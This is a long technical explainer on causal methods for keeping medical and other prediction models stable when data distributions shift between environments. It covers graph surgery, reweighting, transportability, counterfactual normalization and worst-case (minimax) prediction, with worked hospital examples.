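Suppose that aspirin also affected the risk of lung cancer directly, so that the graph contained both A → T and A ↔ T. Aspirin and lung cancer would then be in the same group. If aspirin takers had more cancer, smoking or aspirin could explain it, and no number of records would separate their effects. The ID algorithm would fail here. Shpitser and Pearl proved that it is complete, meaning that it fails only when the distribution is not identifiable.

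Surgery works well in one case with a hidden common cause, which Pearl calls the front-door graph. Suppose a hospital wants to predict recovery (T) from the dose of a drug (D) and the resulting level of the drug in the blood (B). Doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, but the records don't show how sick anyone was. Dosing policy differs between hospitals.

S → D → B → T, D ↔ T

No feature set is stable. With no features, the path S → D → B → T is open. Conditioning on the dose, or on the blood level that results from it, opens S → D ↔ T. The supplement to the 2019 paper gives the surgery rule for this graph:

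P(T | B, do(D)) = Σ_d P(T | d, B) · P(d)

For a patient with a given blood level, the model averages the recovery rates at that level across all possible doses, weighting each dose by how common it was in training. The prediction does not use the patient's own dose. When dosing policy changes, the recovery rates and the dose frequencies both change, but the weighted average does not, because the averaging always restores the same mix of mild and severe cases. This all assumes that the dose affects recovery only through the blood level.

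The formulas make no assumption about the shape of the mechanisms, so the modeller can fit each term with any machine-learning method.

### When the target's own mechanism changes

If cancer itself is more common at some hospitals for reasons that the records don't show, a marker points at the target and no feature set is stable. Surgery can still produce a prediction rule by intervening on the target along with the other mutable variables. This removes the arrows into T and keeps only the mechanisms in which T is a cause. In the aspirin graph, this leaves P(C | T, A), which the modeller rescales to sum to 1 over the two values of T.

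For the patient with aspirin and chest pain, the result is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. This is far above the earlier figures because leaving out P(T) amounts to assuming that half of all patients have cancer. The rule still ranks patients sensibly, and a hospital that knows its own cancer rate can put it back into the formula. With a rate of 5%, the same patient's probability of cancer is 17%.

The same approach works in the lung-damage example when towns differ in their dust masks. Surgery then keeps only P(M | Y), the breathing test's response to lung damage, and the resulting rule uses the test result as its estimate of the damage. Its average squared error is 1.00 in every town. The model that uses both years of dusty work and the breathing test has an error of 0.50 in the training town. If masks halve the damage per year of work, and people in the deployment town have worked in dust for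 2 units longer, the model's error rises to 0.81, which is still lower than the rule's. If they have worked in dust for 10 units longer, its error is 6.8. Intervening on the target protects against any change in how the target arises, but it discards the information in the target's causes.

The procedure also tries this version when the target is not mutable, because erasing arrows can make a distribution identifiable. For example, when aspirin affects cancer directly and shares a hidden cause with it, the records do not determine P(T | do(A)), but they do determine P(C | T, A), which the procedure can use instead.

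### Surgery as reweighting

When no hidden common cause links a mutable variable to the others, the modeller can perform surgery by weighting each training record by 1/P(m | parents), the inverse of the probability of the mutable variable's observed value given its parents. This works because surgery deletes the factor P(m | parents) from the joint distribution, which is the same as dividing by it. Any standard learning method can then fit the weighted records. With several mutable variables, each record's weight is the product of the weights for the individual variables.

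Statisticians have long used inverse probability weights to estimate the effects of treatments from observational data. The weights create an artificial population in which the treatment no longer depends on the common cause (*Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, 2023).

Suppose the training hospital did record smoking, but the finished model won't have access to it. Of 1,000 patients, 500 smoke, and 400 of these take aspirin. Of the 500 non-smokers, 100 take it. Each smoker who takes aspirin gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and each smoker who doesn't gets 1/0.2 = 5, so each group counts as 500 patients. Weighting the non-smokers in the same way also gives two groups of 500, so aspirin and smoking are unrelated in the weighted data. A model that predicts cancer from aspirin and chest pain will then learn the 36%.

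The weights help only because they depend on smoking, which the model does not use. *Generative Flows for Potential Outcomes and Counterfactuals* (2025) points out that weights that depend only on a model's inputs do not change its best solution, provided the model is flexible enough and has unlimited data. If smoking were among the features, reweighting for the prescribing policy would achieve nothing, which fits the earlier finding that recording smoking solves the problem.

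Reweighting is unreliable when some values are rare. If only 1% of smokers did not take aspirin, each of them would have a weight of 100. Among 1,000 smokers, ten people would then count as much as the other 990, and a few unusual cases among them could distort the model. If every smoker took aspirin, no weight could make up for the missing cases. *From Statistical Transportability to Estimating the Effect of Stochastic Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2019) rules out this last case by assuming that every combination of values has a positive probability.

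When weights are large, normalising them lowers the variance of the estimates, as *Active and Passive Causal Inference Learning* (2023) explains. *Stabilized Inverse Probability Weighting via Isotonic Calibration* (2024) describes trimming, which drops the records with extreme weights, and proposes recalibrating the estimated probabilities before inverting them. The 2025 paper on generative flows caps the large weights and shrinks all of them towards equality. But weighting all records equally is ordinary training, so moving the weights closer to equality brings back some dependence on the prescribing policy.

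Reweighting is sometimes possible even with a hidden common cause. *Causal bootstrapping* (Little and Badawy, 2019) resamples the training records so that they look as if they came from the interventional distribution, whenever that distribution is identifiable. In the aspirin graph with smoking unrecorded, the right weight is 1/P(A | T), which requires only the diagnosis. At the training hospital, 68% of cancer patients take aspirin, so each cancer patient who takes it gets a weight of about 1.5. *Mechanism Learning* (2024) uses the same technique for front-door graphs like the one in the dosing example.

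### What the method guarantees

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the procedure is sound, meaning that every rule it returns is stable. The rules are stable because every distribution in the search intervenes on all the mutable variables. They also prove that the procedure is complete, meaning that if it finds nothing, no stable rule of this kind exists. Both results depend on the graph and its markers being correct.

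The completeness proof covers interventions on other variables as well as the mutable ones. Lee, Rahman and Kocaoglu (2023), in *Finding Invariant Predictors Efficiently via Causal Structure*, point out that the published algorithm does not explicitly search these larger intervention sets, so a programmer who implements it exactly as written could miss a valid rule.

Every stable feature set is a special case of surgery. Suppose that P(T | Z) is stable. No hidden cause or backward path can link a mutable feature in Z to the target, because conditioning on that feature would then open a path from its marker. Observing the feature therefore has the same effect on the target's distribution as setting it. Given Z, mutable variables outside Z have no influence on the target, so setting them does not change its distribution. P(T | Z) therefore equals an interventional distribution that the surgery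 procedure considers.

Surgery can reproduce the rule for a stable feature set. In the lung-damage example, deleting the mechanisms of dusty work and sick leave gives P(Y | W) · P(M | Y), which is the rule for the stable set {W, M}. Surgery also gives rules in the aspirin and dosing examples, which have no useful stable set, so it solves strictly more problems than feature selection.

Graph surgery can also help when a reasonable stable set exists. Lee and colleagues describe a hypothetical model of pneumonia severity in which hospital equipment is mutable. The patient's asthma status, the X-ray and the equipment form a stable set. Intensive-care admission would also be informative, but conditioning on admission makes severity depend on the equipment, so feature selection has to leave it out. Surgery sets the equipment instead of conditioning on it, and can then use the admission record.

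Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that surgery predicts at least as well as any other rule that transfers to a new environment without adjustment. They also prove that in some graphs, including the front-door graph, surgery has the lowest worst-case risk.

### A faster search

The procedure runs the ID algorithm at least once for each subset of the non-mutable features, and 25 such features have more than 33 million subsets. Lee and colleagues developed an algorithm that avoids going through every subset by building candidates from the graph.

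The algorithm starts from the largest group of variables around the target in which bidirected edges connect all the members and every member leads to the target along arrows inside the group. If a marker points at a member of this group, the algorithm stops, because no rule that does not intervene on the target can be both stable and identifiable. Otherwise it intervenes on the group's direct causes and adds the group's members as features one at a time, each time choosing the one that reduces the error most. It then repeats the process with the target's direct effects and with the variables that share a hidden cause with the target.

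Its running time, counted in calls to the ID algorithm, grows polynomially with the size of the graph instead of exponentially. However, the algorithm guarantees only that it will find at least one rule if any exists, and that rule may not be the best. It also stops whenever a marker points at the target itself, since Lee and colleagues do not count rules that intervene on the target.

Lee and colleagues compared the faster search with the exhaustive one on random graphs with 16, 25 and 32 recorded variables. With 32 variables, the exhaustive search found no rule in the first 100 seconds. On protein measurements from human cells, with an 11-variable graph, both searches reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.80. On a larger benchmark graph for patient monitoring, with a two-minute limit, the faster search reached 0.83 and the exhaustive one 0.57. Logistic regression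 scored just over 0.5 on both datasets, but it used only three features in one case and five in the other, so it was a weak stand-in for ordinary training.

### Simulations and bike rentals

Subbaswamy and colleagues also tested surgery in their simulations of the aspirin graph, which used linear mechanisms. They trained it on 1,000 records from one environment, whereas ordinary regression and the dataset search of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues had 10,000 records from ten environments. In the main example, surgery's error varied as little across prescribing policies as the dataset search's did, and it was lower. Near the training policies, ordinary regression was more accurate than surgery too.

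Over 500 repetitions, surgery was the only consistently stable method. The dataset search chose all the features in 70% of the runs, which made it equivalent to ordinary regression. When the target's mechanism varied instead, the search chose all the features in 60% of the runs, and surgery was again stable. These results confirm the theory under ideal conditions, since surgery had the correct graph and the shifts were extreme. The strength of smoking's effect on aspirin ranged from −100 to 100 in the test environments, while nearly all the training values lay between −3 and 3.

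The test on real data used 17,379 hourly records from a bike-rental scheme, covering two years. The task was to predict the square root of the number of rentals from temperature, "feeling" temperature, wind speed and humidity. For each year, Subbaswamy and colleagues held out one season and trained on the other three. They drew a plausible graph in which unrecorded time-related factors affect both weather and rentals, and marked temperature, wind and humidity as mutable. If the graph is right, no stable feature set exists. The surgery rule predicts rentals from all four weather variables, then averages over the temperatures typical for the recorded wind and humidity.

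The table gives the mean squared error for each held-out season. It includes anchor regression, which assumes that shifts are limited in size.

| Held-out season | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression | Dataset search | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, season 1 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 42.2 | 20.7 |
| Year 1, season 2 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 29.9 | 23.8 |
| Year 1, season 3 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 29.9 |
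| Year 1, season 4 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| Year 2, season 1 | 32.5 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Year 2, season 2 | 39.3 | 39.2 | 46.1 | 39.5 |
| Year 2, season 3 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 54.8 |
| Year 2, season 4 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 44.4 |

Surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight cases and was clearly worse than ordinary regression in two. Its average error across all eight was 34.7, compared with 33.9 for ordinary regression and 33.5 for anchor regression. Subbaswamy and colleagues observe that surgery tended to win in seasons 3 and 4, where ordinary regression had large errors, and attribute this to stability. The pattern holds in three of those four cases, but in the fourth, surgery had the largest error in the table.

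They also argue that the poor results of the dataset search somewhat support their graph, which implies that no stable feature set exists. This is weak evidence, since three training seasons may be too few to reveal which features are stable. Nobody knows the true graph for this dataset, so we can't tell from the experiment whether surgery did worse in two seasons because the graph was wrong or because the weather did not shift enough to justify discarding the information that surgery removes.

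### Measuring what has changed

Surgery deletes a mechanism because its new form is unknown. If the modeller has some data from the deployment environment, they may be able to replace the mechanism instead. Pearl and Bareinboim called this problem statistical transportability, and Correa and Bareinboim gave a complete solution.

In their example, a company wants to predict from the format of an advertisement (X) whether a customer will buy the product (Y). The customer's age (W) affects both. The company is expanding into another country, where one of three things may differ. If it is the age distribution, census data from the new country are enough. Writing P* for probabilities there, the company can combine them with its existing records:

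P*(y | x) = Σ_w P(y | x, w) · P(x | w) · P*(w) / Σ_w P(x | w) · P*(w)

If the company chooses formats differently in the new country, it needs the new policy P*(x | w). If customers there buy differently, the company has to learn the prediction rule for that country from scratch.

Correa and Bareinboim's algorithm generalises this reasoning to any graph with hidden common causes. It splits the desired prediction rule into terms, much as the ID algorithm does. Terms with no marker can come from the training data if they are identifiable, and the rest must come from deployment data. If the algorithm fails, no method can compute the rule from the available data without further assumptions. The algorithm can also show that the modeller needs to measure a variable in the new environment even though that variable does not appear in the prediction rule.

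In the aspirin example, if smoking is recorded in training, the prescribing policy is the only term that needs replacing. A sample of the second hospital's prescriptions, broken down by smoking status, would be enough to give the correct 26%. If smoking is unrecorded, cancer and aspirin form a single term that contains a marker. The modeller would then need diagnoses from the second hospital, which are often missing.

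*Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (Choi, 2026) shows how much unlabelled data can help when the target's own mechanism changes. In its air-quality example, a reference instrument measures the concentration of a pollutant (Y), cheap sensors give readings (Z) that respond to it, and the weather (C) affects both the concentration and the readings. Weather and pollution may change between environments, and only the sensors' response, P(Z | Y, C), stays fixed. Graph surgery keeps this kind of mechanism when it intervenes on the target.

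Graph surgery would stop there and rescale, whereas Choi uses sensor readings from the deployment environment to estimate how pollution has changed. The method looks for the distribution of Y that would produce those readings. For instance, if a sensor reads twice the concentration plus noise that averages zero, and the average reading is 2, the average concentration must be 1. The method then applies conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out records to build an interval that should contain the true value with a chosen probability, here 90%. It gives more weight to held-out records that resemble the new environment.

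You cannot tell from the readings alone whether the sensors have stayed the same. In an example from Choi, the same shift in readings implies an average outcome of 2 if the sensor response stays fixed, but 1 if the distribution of the outcome given the reading stays fixed. Noisy sensors are also a problem. In one calculation with a weak sensor and 2,000 unlabelled readings, the intervals contained the true value only 84% of the time, and more training-environment data would not have helped.

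In simulations where the assumption held, the method's intervals covered the true value 90% of the time, against 85% for intervals of the same average length that corrected only for changes in the inputs. Coverage was also 90% on 7,344 hourly records from a real air-quality dataset when Choi constructed the shifts so that the sensor response stayed fixed. However, it fell to 71% from spring to autumn, below the 75% obtained with no correction, and to 49% from one year to the next. According to the dataset's documentation, the sensors drifted, so the one mechanism the method treats as fixed may have changed. Choi notes that coarse weather categories or a badly fitting model could also explain the failures.

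## Can a single causal link be removed instead of a whole mechanism?

Graph surgery deletes every arrow into a mutable variable, including arrows that are the same in every environment. Suppose a hospital predicts the severity of a patient's flu using, among other features, the dose of an antiviral drug. Doctors set the dose partly by body weight, following the same instructions everywhere, and partly by how ill the patient seems, which some hospitals take into account more than others. Heavier patients also tend to get more severe flu, and the records don't show weight. A high dose is therefore partly a sign of weight, which is useful at any hospital, and partly a sign of local habits. Surgery on the dose discards the information about weight along with the effect of local habits.

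### Unstable edges

An unstable edge is a single causal link whose strength or form may change between environments. Here the modeller marks the arrow from severity to dose as unstable and leaves the influence of weight unmarked.

Subbaswamy and colleagues call a change in only the strength of a link X → V an edge-strength shift. They measure strength by the natural direct effect, the average change in V when X goes from x to x′ while V's other causes keep the values they had under x. In the example, this is how much more of the drug doctors give to a sicker patient of the same weight.

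This notation also covers the shifts in the earlier sections. A mechanism shift in V means every arrow into V is unstable. If V has no causes in the graph, the modeller adds a node for the environment and marks its arrow into V as unstable. The graph doesn't show what kind of change to expect, so a change in V's average looks the same as a change in how V responds to the added node.

Subbaswamy and colleagues (2022) prove that a predictive distribution is stable if the target's own mechanism does not change and no open path from the features to the target contains an unstable edge. In an example from Rich Caruana and co-authors, a model trained on hospital patients with pneumonia learned that people with asthma were less likely to die, because the hospital tended to send them straight to intensive care. But the model was meant to help decide whom to admit. *Should I Include This Edge In My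 Prediction?* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) marks the arrow from asthma to intensive care as unstable. If the records don't show who went to intensive care, the path asthma → intensive care → death is open and the prediction is unstable. If they do show this, the model can condition on intensive care, which blocks the path.

As worded, the theorem covers only paths that start at a feature, which is not quite enough. Suppose a drug's effect on fever differs between hospitals, doctors choose the dose without regard to severity, and the model uses only the patient's temperature. The only path from temperature to severity is a stable arrow, but the same temperature indicates more severe illness at a hospital where the drug works better. The proof handles this case by also covering paths that start at the cause end of the unstable edge, here dose → temperature ← severity.

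The proof converts each unstable arrow into a marker on the variable it points to. Marking one arrow into a variable as unstable therefore gives the same stable feature sets as marking the variable's whole mechanism, and surgery deletes every arrow into the variable in both cases. Only counterfactual methods can use the information about which arrow is unstable.

### Three ways to disable a link

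Subbaswamy and colleagues compare three operations on a graph with four variables, which fits the flu example. Let V be the patient's age, Y the severity of the flu (the target), X the dose and Z the patient's temperature. The drug lowers the temperature and the illness raises it:

V → Y, Y → X (unstable), Y ↔ X, Y → Z, X → Z

Conditioning (level 1) can use only age, because using the dose brings in the unstable arrow directly and using the temperature brings it in through the path Z ← X ← Y. The best stable rule at this level is therefore P(Y | V), which ignores dose and temperature.

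Intervening, their level 2, is graph surgery. Setting the dose removes both the unstable arrow and the hidden link through weight, and leaves

P(Y | V, Z, do(X)) ∝ P(Y | V) · P(Z | X, Y)

This rule recovers the information in the temperature. A patient with a mild fever on a high dose is probably more ill than one with the same fever and no drug.

Level 3 uses a counterfactual, the value a variable would have had for the same patient if something had been different. X(Y = 0) is the dose the patient would have received if severity had been zero, so it depends on weight but not on how the doctor responds to illness. Predicting from age, this hypothetical dose, and the temperature under the dose actually given removes only the unstable arrow.

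A numerical example shows how much each level can gain. Suppose age has mean 0 and variance 1, severity is age plus noise, the dose is severity plus noise, and the temperature is severity minus dose plus noise. Each noise term has variance 1, and weight gives the noise terms for severity and dose a correlation of 0.8. At the deployment hospital, doctors respond three times as strongly to severity. The table gives the average squared error of the best rule of each kind, fitted at the training hospital.

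| Rule | Error at training hospital | Error at deployment hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all features | 0.09 | 1.58 |
| Level 1: age only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Level 2: surgery on the dose | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Level 3: counterfactual dose | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The errors of the three stable rules don't change. This fits a theorem in the 2019 paper that a stable predictor has the same mean squared error in every environment if the model is linear and the noise is normally distributed.

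However, the hospital could not use the level 3 rule here. It would have to calculate the weight-based dose by subtracting whatever the doctor added for severity from the recorded dose. That requires knowing the severity, which the model is supposed to predict, and how strongly doctors at the new hospital respond to it. The 0.26 is what the rule would achieve if the weight-based dose were known.

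The surgery rule, by contrast, relies on the temperature the patient would have had without the drug, which in these units is Z + X. The hospital can calculate this counterfactual because the dose is on record and the drug has the same effect everywhere.

### Why each level contains the one below

Every stable feature set is a special case of surgery, so level 2 contains level 1. Level 3 also contains level 2. Let Y(w) be the value Y would take if W were set to w. If every variable responds to the same setting w, Y(w) has the same distribution as Y under do(w), so any surgery rule P(Y | Z, do(W)) can be written as P(Y(W) | Z(W)).

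Counterfactuals can remove a single causal link because they allow a variable to have different values on different arrows. In the flu example, severity is zero when it determines the dose but keeps its real value when it causes fever. An intervention cannot do this, because it sets a variable to one value for all its effects. Counterfactuals can also replace one mechanism with another, which Subbaswamy and colleagues used in 2022 to characterise the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk.

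Because the levels are nested, if no stable counterfactual distribution exists, surgery and feature selection can't find a stable distribution either. Distributions at the higher levels are harder to learn from data, though, and a counterfactual distribution usually requires assumptions that surgery does not.

### Counterfactual normalization

The practical method at level 3 predates the hierarchy. In *Counterfactual Normalization*, Subbaswamy and Saria (2018) replace a feature with an estimate of what it would have been without the influence of some of its causes. In their example, a hospital screens for meningitis (T) using blood pressure (B) and whether the patient takes beta blockers (D). Beta blockers lower blood pressure, and meningitis can also make it drop dangerously. The graph has the same shape as the one in the aspirin example, with unrecorded smoking again linking the disease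 to the prescription, so no useful feature set is stable.

With linear mechanisms, the calculation has three steps:

1. Fit the equation B = w₁T + w₂D + noise to the training records, which include the diagnosis.
2. For each patient, compute the adjusted blood pressure B* = B − w₂D.
3. Fit a model that predicts T from B* alone.

If beta blockers lower blood pressure by 15 points, w₂ is −15, so a reading of 95 in a patient who takes them is adjusted to 110. The adjusted value depends on meningitis and noise but not on the drug, so the prescribing policy no longer affects it.

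At prediction time, the hospital needs only the patient's blood pressure, their prescription and the stored value of w₂, not the diagnosis, the patient's smoking status or the local prescribing policy. But it must have a record of every cause whose effect it subtracts, and that effect must be the same as in training. The method therefore cuts the stable arrow from beta blockers to blood pressure, rather than the unstable arrow from smoking to beta blockers. After this cut, blood pressure no longer carries information about the prescription.

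In this example, adjusting blood pressure gives the same result as surgery. The adjusted blood pressure has the distribution P(B* | T), which under the linear equation equals P(B | T, D), so the rule P(T | B*) is proportional to P(T) · P(B | T, D). Surgery reaches this formula without assuming a linear equation. Subbaswamy and colleagues list this as an advantage of surgery in their 2019 paper, which describes the older method as requiring linear mechanisms. Strictly, the older method requires only additive mechanisms, in which causes do not interact. Each cause's contribution can be nonlinear, such as a treatment effect that fades over time.

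For larger graphs, Subbaswamy and Saria give an algorithm that starts with all the features and removes those with an open unstable path to the target, treating any path through a hidden variable as unstable. It then reconsiders the removed features, taking effects before their causes. It restores a feature unchanged if the earlier removals have closed its unstable paths. If the remaining unstable paths all pass through recorded causes of the feature, it restores an adjusted version. Adjustment can't help if an unstable path leaves through one of the feature's effects, because subtracting the influence of the feature's causes does not change what the feature influences.

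### What the experiments found

Subbaswamy and Saria first simulated the meningitis graph with linear mechanisms. They set the strength of the link from smoking to beta blockers to 2 in training and varied it from −3 to 7 across 100 test environments. The adjusted model's error stayed constant, while ordinary regression's error grew roughly with the square of the change in strength. But ordinary regression was better when the strength was close to its training value.

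They then simulated two hospitals that differed in how a chronic condition and its treatment related to the target disease. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it.

| Model | Training hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| All original features | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Adjusted blood pressure only | 0.96 | 0.97 |
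| Adjusted blood pressure plus original features | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The adjusted model was slightly more accurate even at the training hospital. Treatment adds variation to blood pressure that is unrelated to the disease, and the adjustment removes it. Subbaswamy and Saria measured how well the most informative feature separated the two groups of patients by dividing the squared distance between the group averages by the sum of the group variances. With the adjustment, this ratio rose from 0.66 to 3.13. Adding the original features back in made the model less stable, because it could again learn from the unstable paths.

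These results depend on a good estimate of the adjustment. When Subbaswamy and Saria added increasing amounts of random noise to the adjusted values, the adjusted model eventually did worse at the second hospital than the model that also had the original features. The noise hid both the signal in blood pressure and the correction.

The real data came from 27,633 hospital patients, 388 of whom had a form of sepsis that affects the blood. The feature to adjust was INR, a measure of how readily blood clots. Subbaswamy and Saria created the shift by discarding 90% of the treated patients without sepsis from the data used for training and the first test. They tested the models again on an untouched third of the records and repeated the procedure 100 times. Since sepsis was rare, they emphasised the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is more sensitive to false alarms than the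 AUROC.

| Model | AUPRC, biased data | AUPRC, untouched data |
|---|---|---|
| All original features | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Adjusted INR, without the original INR or treatments | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Adjusted INR plus original INR | 0.45 | 0.24 |

The adjusted model's performance fell less and was the best on the untouched data, although the AUROC scores there were almost identical (0.96, against 0.95 for the others). AUPRC would have fallen somewhat for any model, because sepsis was rarer in the untouched data (1.4% of patients, against 2%) and false alarms make up a larger share of alerts when a disease is rarer. In the conference abstract, Subbaswamy and Saria call the loss of accuracy in the training environment minimal. That fits the simulated hospitals better than the sepsis data, where AUPRC fell from 0.45 to 0.38.

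The sepsis test also favoured the method in some ways. The shift was exactly the kind the graph described. With so few cases, Subbaswamy and Saria guided the regression with prior estimates that put the effect of each treatment and condition near +1 or −1, depending on whether it was known to raise or lower INR. They could do this because the effects of these drugs and diseases on clotting are well understood, which is not true of most features.

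### What counterfactuals require

To calculate a counterfactual, the modeller infers the outside influences on a patient from what happened to that patient, changes the mechanism in question, and recomputes the outcome with those influences held fixed. The first step is easy in a linear model because the outside influences are whatever the equation leaves unexplained. Without an assumption about the form of the mechanism, the data may be consistent with many answers.

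In the aspirin example, the drug cuts the rate of chest pain among cancer patients from 80% to 40%. Consider a cancer patient who is on aspirin and has no pain. If aspirin never causes pain, the probability that this patient would have had pain without it is 67%. If aspirin relieves pain in some patients and causes it in others, the probability can be as high as 100%. A randomised trial could not determine the probability, because it would only confirm the 80% and the 40%, and nobody can observe the same patient both with and without aspirin at the same moment. Surgery needs only the two percentages. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that an experiment can check any interventional prediction but not every counterfactual one, and that the modeller must choose between strong assumptions about the mechanisms and counterfactuals that nobody can test.

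Much of the later work makes a similar choice. *Unsupervised Structural-Counterfactual Generation under Domain Shift* (2025) tests its method on data in which the original environment's mechanism is invertible. This common assumption means that the recorded causes and effect determine the noise exactly, so each patient has a single counterfactual value in the original environment. In a new environment, the counterfactual value also depends on the mechanism there. The same difficulty arises in the flu example, where the weight-based dose depends on how doctors at the new hospital respond to severity.

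Other researchers have tried to avoid computing individual counterfactuals. Veitch and co-authors add a training penalty that pushes a text classifier towards counterfactual invariance. In *Causal Information Splitting*, Mazaheri, Mastakouri and colleagues use information theory to select and construct stable features from variables further downstream when the target's causes and direct effects are both unrecorded.

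The search for surgery rules is complete, but in 2022 Subbaswamy and colleagues listed a complete algorithm for level 3 as an open problem, and it is not clear whether anyone has found one since. Because the levels are nested, if such an algorithm found no stable distribution, that would prove that none of any of the three kinds exists. Research on counterfactuals and transfer between environments has continued. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), for example, gives graphical conditions for sets of counterfactuals. For now, a modeller who finds no stable rule with surgery can try counterfactual normalization, but a stable counterfactual rule may still exist even if both methods fail.

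## Is the stable predictor also the best one in the worst case?

The methods described so far look for a predictive distribution that is the same in every environment. A hospital that buys a model is more likely to ask how large the model's errors could become. The worst-case risk of a rule is its largest expected loss in any environment that the selection diagram allows, and a minimax predictor minimizes this risk. A stable rule can still have large errors. In the aspirin example, predicting the overall cancer rate for every patient did worse at the second hospital than a model trained in the ordinary way.

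### When the two aims coincide

In the lung-damage example, the stable set {W, M} (years of dusty work and the breathing test) is also the minimax choice. Suppose a rival model also uses sick leave. For any town, imagine a second town that is identical except that people take sick leave at random, regardless of the state of their lungs. The stable model ignores sick leave, so it has the same error in both towns. The rival cannot do better than the stable model in the second town, because sick leave carries no information there. This holds for every starting town, including the one where the stable model does worst, so the rival's worst-case error is at least as high as the stable model's.

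Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved a result of this kind for stable feature sets. The result depends on which environments are possible. If the breathing test could also change arbitrarily, the minimax choice would be the model that uses W alone.

Subbaswamy and colleagues (2019) extend the argument to surgery. They state that either of two conditions is enough to make the surgery rule minimax for squared error. Both conditions concern the surgery distribution that uses all the non-mutable features, and the records must determine this distribution.

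- The distribution equals an ordinary P(T | Z) for some feature set Z, as in the lung-damage example.
- The distribution does not depend on the values of the mutable variables. This happens in the front-door example, where the prediction uses the drug's level in the blood but not the dose.

The argument above supports the first condition, but the second needs a further assumption. The proof of the second assumes that the recovery rate at a given blood level is the same whether doctors choose doses by severity or at random, and the two rates can differ. Suppose there are two hidden types of patient, equally common, and the dose almost completely determines the blood level. A complication affects 20% of the first type at a low blood level and none at a high level, and the reverse holds for the second type. The surgery predictor gives everyone a 10% probability of the complication. At a hospital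 that nearly always chooses the wrong dose for the patient's type, about 20% have the complication, and the surgery predictor's mean squared error is 0.17. A model that gives everyone a 20% probability has an error of 0.16 there and smaller errors everywhere else, so the surgery predictor is not minimax.

This problem disappears if the hidden cause changes the outcome by the same amount at every blood level. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) helps to explain why. In its model, the target is Y = f(X) + ξ, where the causal function f is the effect of the features X, and ξ is everything else, including hidden causes that also influence X. Environments differ only through interventions on the features, so the error of the causal function is the variance of ξ in all of them. If one possible environment breaks the link between X and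 the hidden causes, as a hospital would by assigning doses by lottery, then X carries no information about ξ there, and no rule can have a smaller error than the variance of ξ. Every rival therefore has a worst case at least as bad as the causal function's. In linear models, the causal function is also minimax if interventions can make the features vary without limit in every direction.

The 2019 paper proves that surgery predicts at least as well as any other rule that transfers without adjustment, but the proof compares the rules by their validation loss in the training environment, not by their worst-case loss. If each stable rule's errors are the same in every environment, as in linear models with normal noise, the stable rule that is most accurate in training is also the most accurate in the worst case. If the errors vary between environments, it may not be.

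### A case where they part

Subbaswamy and colleagues (2022) show with a small example that surgery is not always minimax. The example has three binary variables, which we can read as illness, drug and cure. Half of a clinic's patients have illness A and half have illness B. A model must predict which illness a patient has from the drug they took and whether it cured them. The right drug cures half of the patients who take it, and the wrong drug cures nobody.

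A cured patient must have the illness that the drug treats. For an uncured patient, the probability of having that illness depends on how often the doctors choose the right drug, which varies between clinics. If they are right for a share α of patients with each illness, the probability is α/(2 − α), which is 67% at a clinic where doctors are right 80% of the time. Surgery deletes the prescribing policy and gives 33%, which is correct at a clinic where doctors choose by tossing a coin.

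The table gives the mean squared error of four rules at three clinics.

| Rule | Probability for an uncured patient | Doctors always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training where doctors are right 80% of the time | 67% | 0.056 | 0.250 | 0.444 |
| Stable feature set (no features) | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Surgery | 33% | 0.222 | 0.167 | 0.111 |
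| Minimax | 41% | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.172 |

The 41% comes from a theorem in game theory that Subbaswamy and colleagues apply to dataset shift. The theorem covers classification with a bounded loss (one that cannot exceed a fixed limit), such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome coded as 0 or 1. For any such loss there is a hardest environment, where the lowest achievable loss is higher than in any other environment. The best predictor for the hardest environment is minimax over all of them. In this example, the hardest clinic is one where doctors are right 59% of the time. A model trained there learns the 41%, and its error is 0.172 at every clinic.

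Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the surgery rule is the best predictor for an environment in which the mutable variable is uniform, with all its values equally likely whatever its causes. This environment is not necessarily the hardest one. To obtain the minimax rule, the modeller has to replace the mutable variable's mechanism with the one from the hardest environment, which is a counterfactual operation at level 3 of the causal hierarchy.

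The minimax rule also depends on how the modeller measures error. Log loss penalises a confident mistake without limit, and using it changes the minimax figure for an uncured patient from 41% to 38%. The surgery rule gives 33% in both cases.

If the clinics' values of α are spread evenly between 0 and 1, surgery has a lower average error (0.167) than the minimax rule (0.172). This is because a rule's average error over many prescribing policies equals its error under the average policy. When the policies are spread evenly, the average policy is the uniform one, and surgery gives the best rule for that policy.

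### Training against the worst environment

The modeller does not know the hardest environment in advance. Subbaswamy and colleagues propose a method that looks for it while fitting the model:

1. Estimate the policy in the training records, P(W | parents), where W is the mutable variable.
2. Choose an initial alternative policy Q, and weight each record by Q(W | parents) / P(W | parents). The weighted records resemble those of a hospital that follows Q.
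3. Adjust Q slightly in the direction that increases the model's weighted loss.
4. Adjust the model slightly in the direction that reduces its weighted loss.
5. Repeat the last two steps many times, and return the average of the model's parameters over all the repetitions.

Suppose the modeller starts with the 67% rule from the clinic where doctors are right 80% of the time. This rule does worst where doctors are usually wrong, so the weights shift towards such clinics and the figure falls. If it falls below 41%, the rule does worst where doctors are usually right, and the weights push the figure up again. At the balance point, each patient with the right drug has a weight of 0.73 and each patient with the wrong drug 2.07.

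The method does not limit how far Q can be from the training policy, but like other reweighting methods, it cannot make up for combinations of values that never occur in the records. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe it as a starting point because alternating searches like this often have trouble converging. In their experiment, the result was quite sensitive to the size of the adjustments.

### The sepsis experiment

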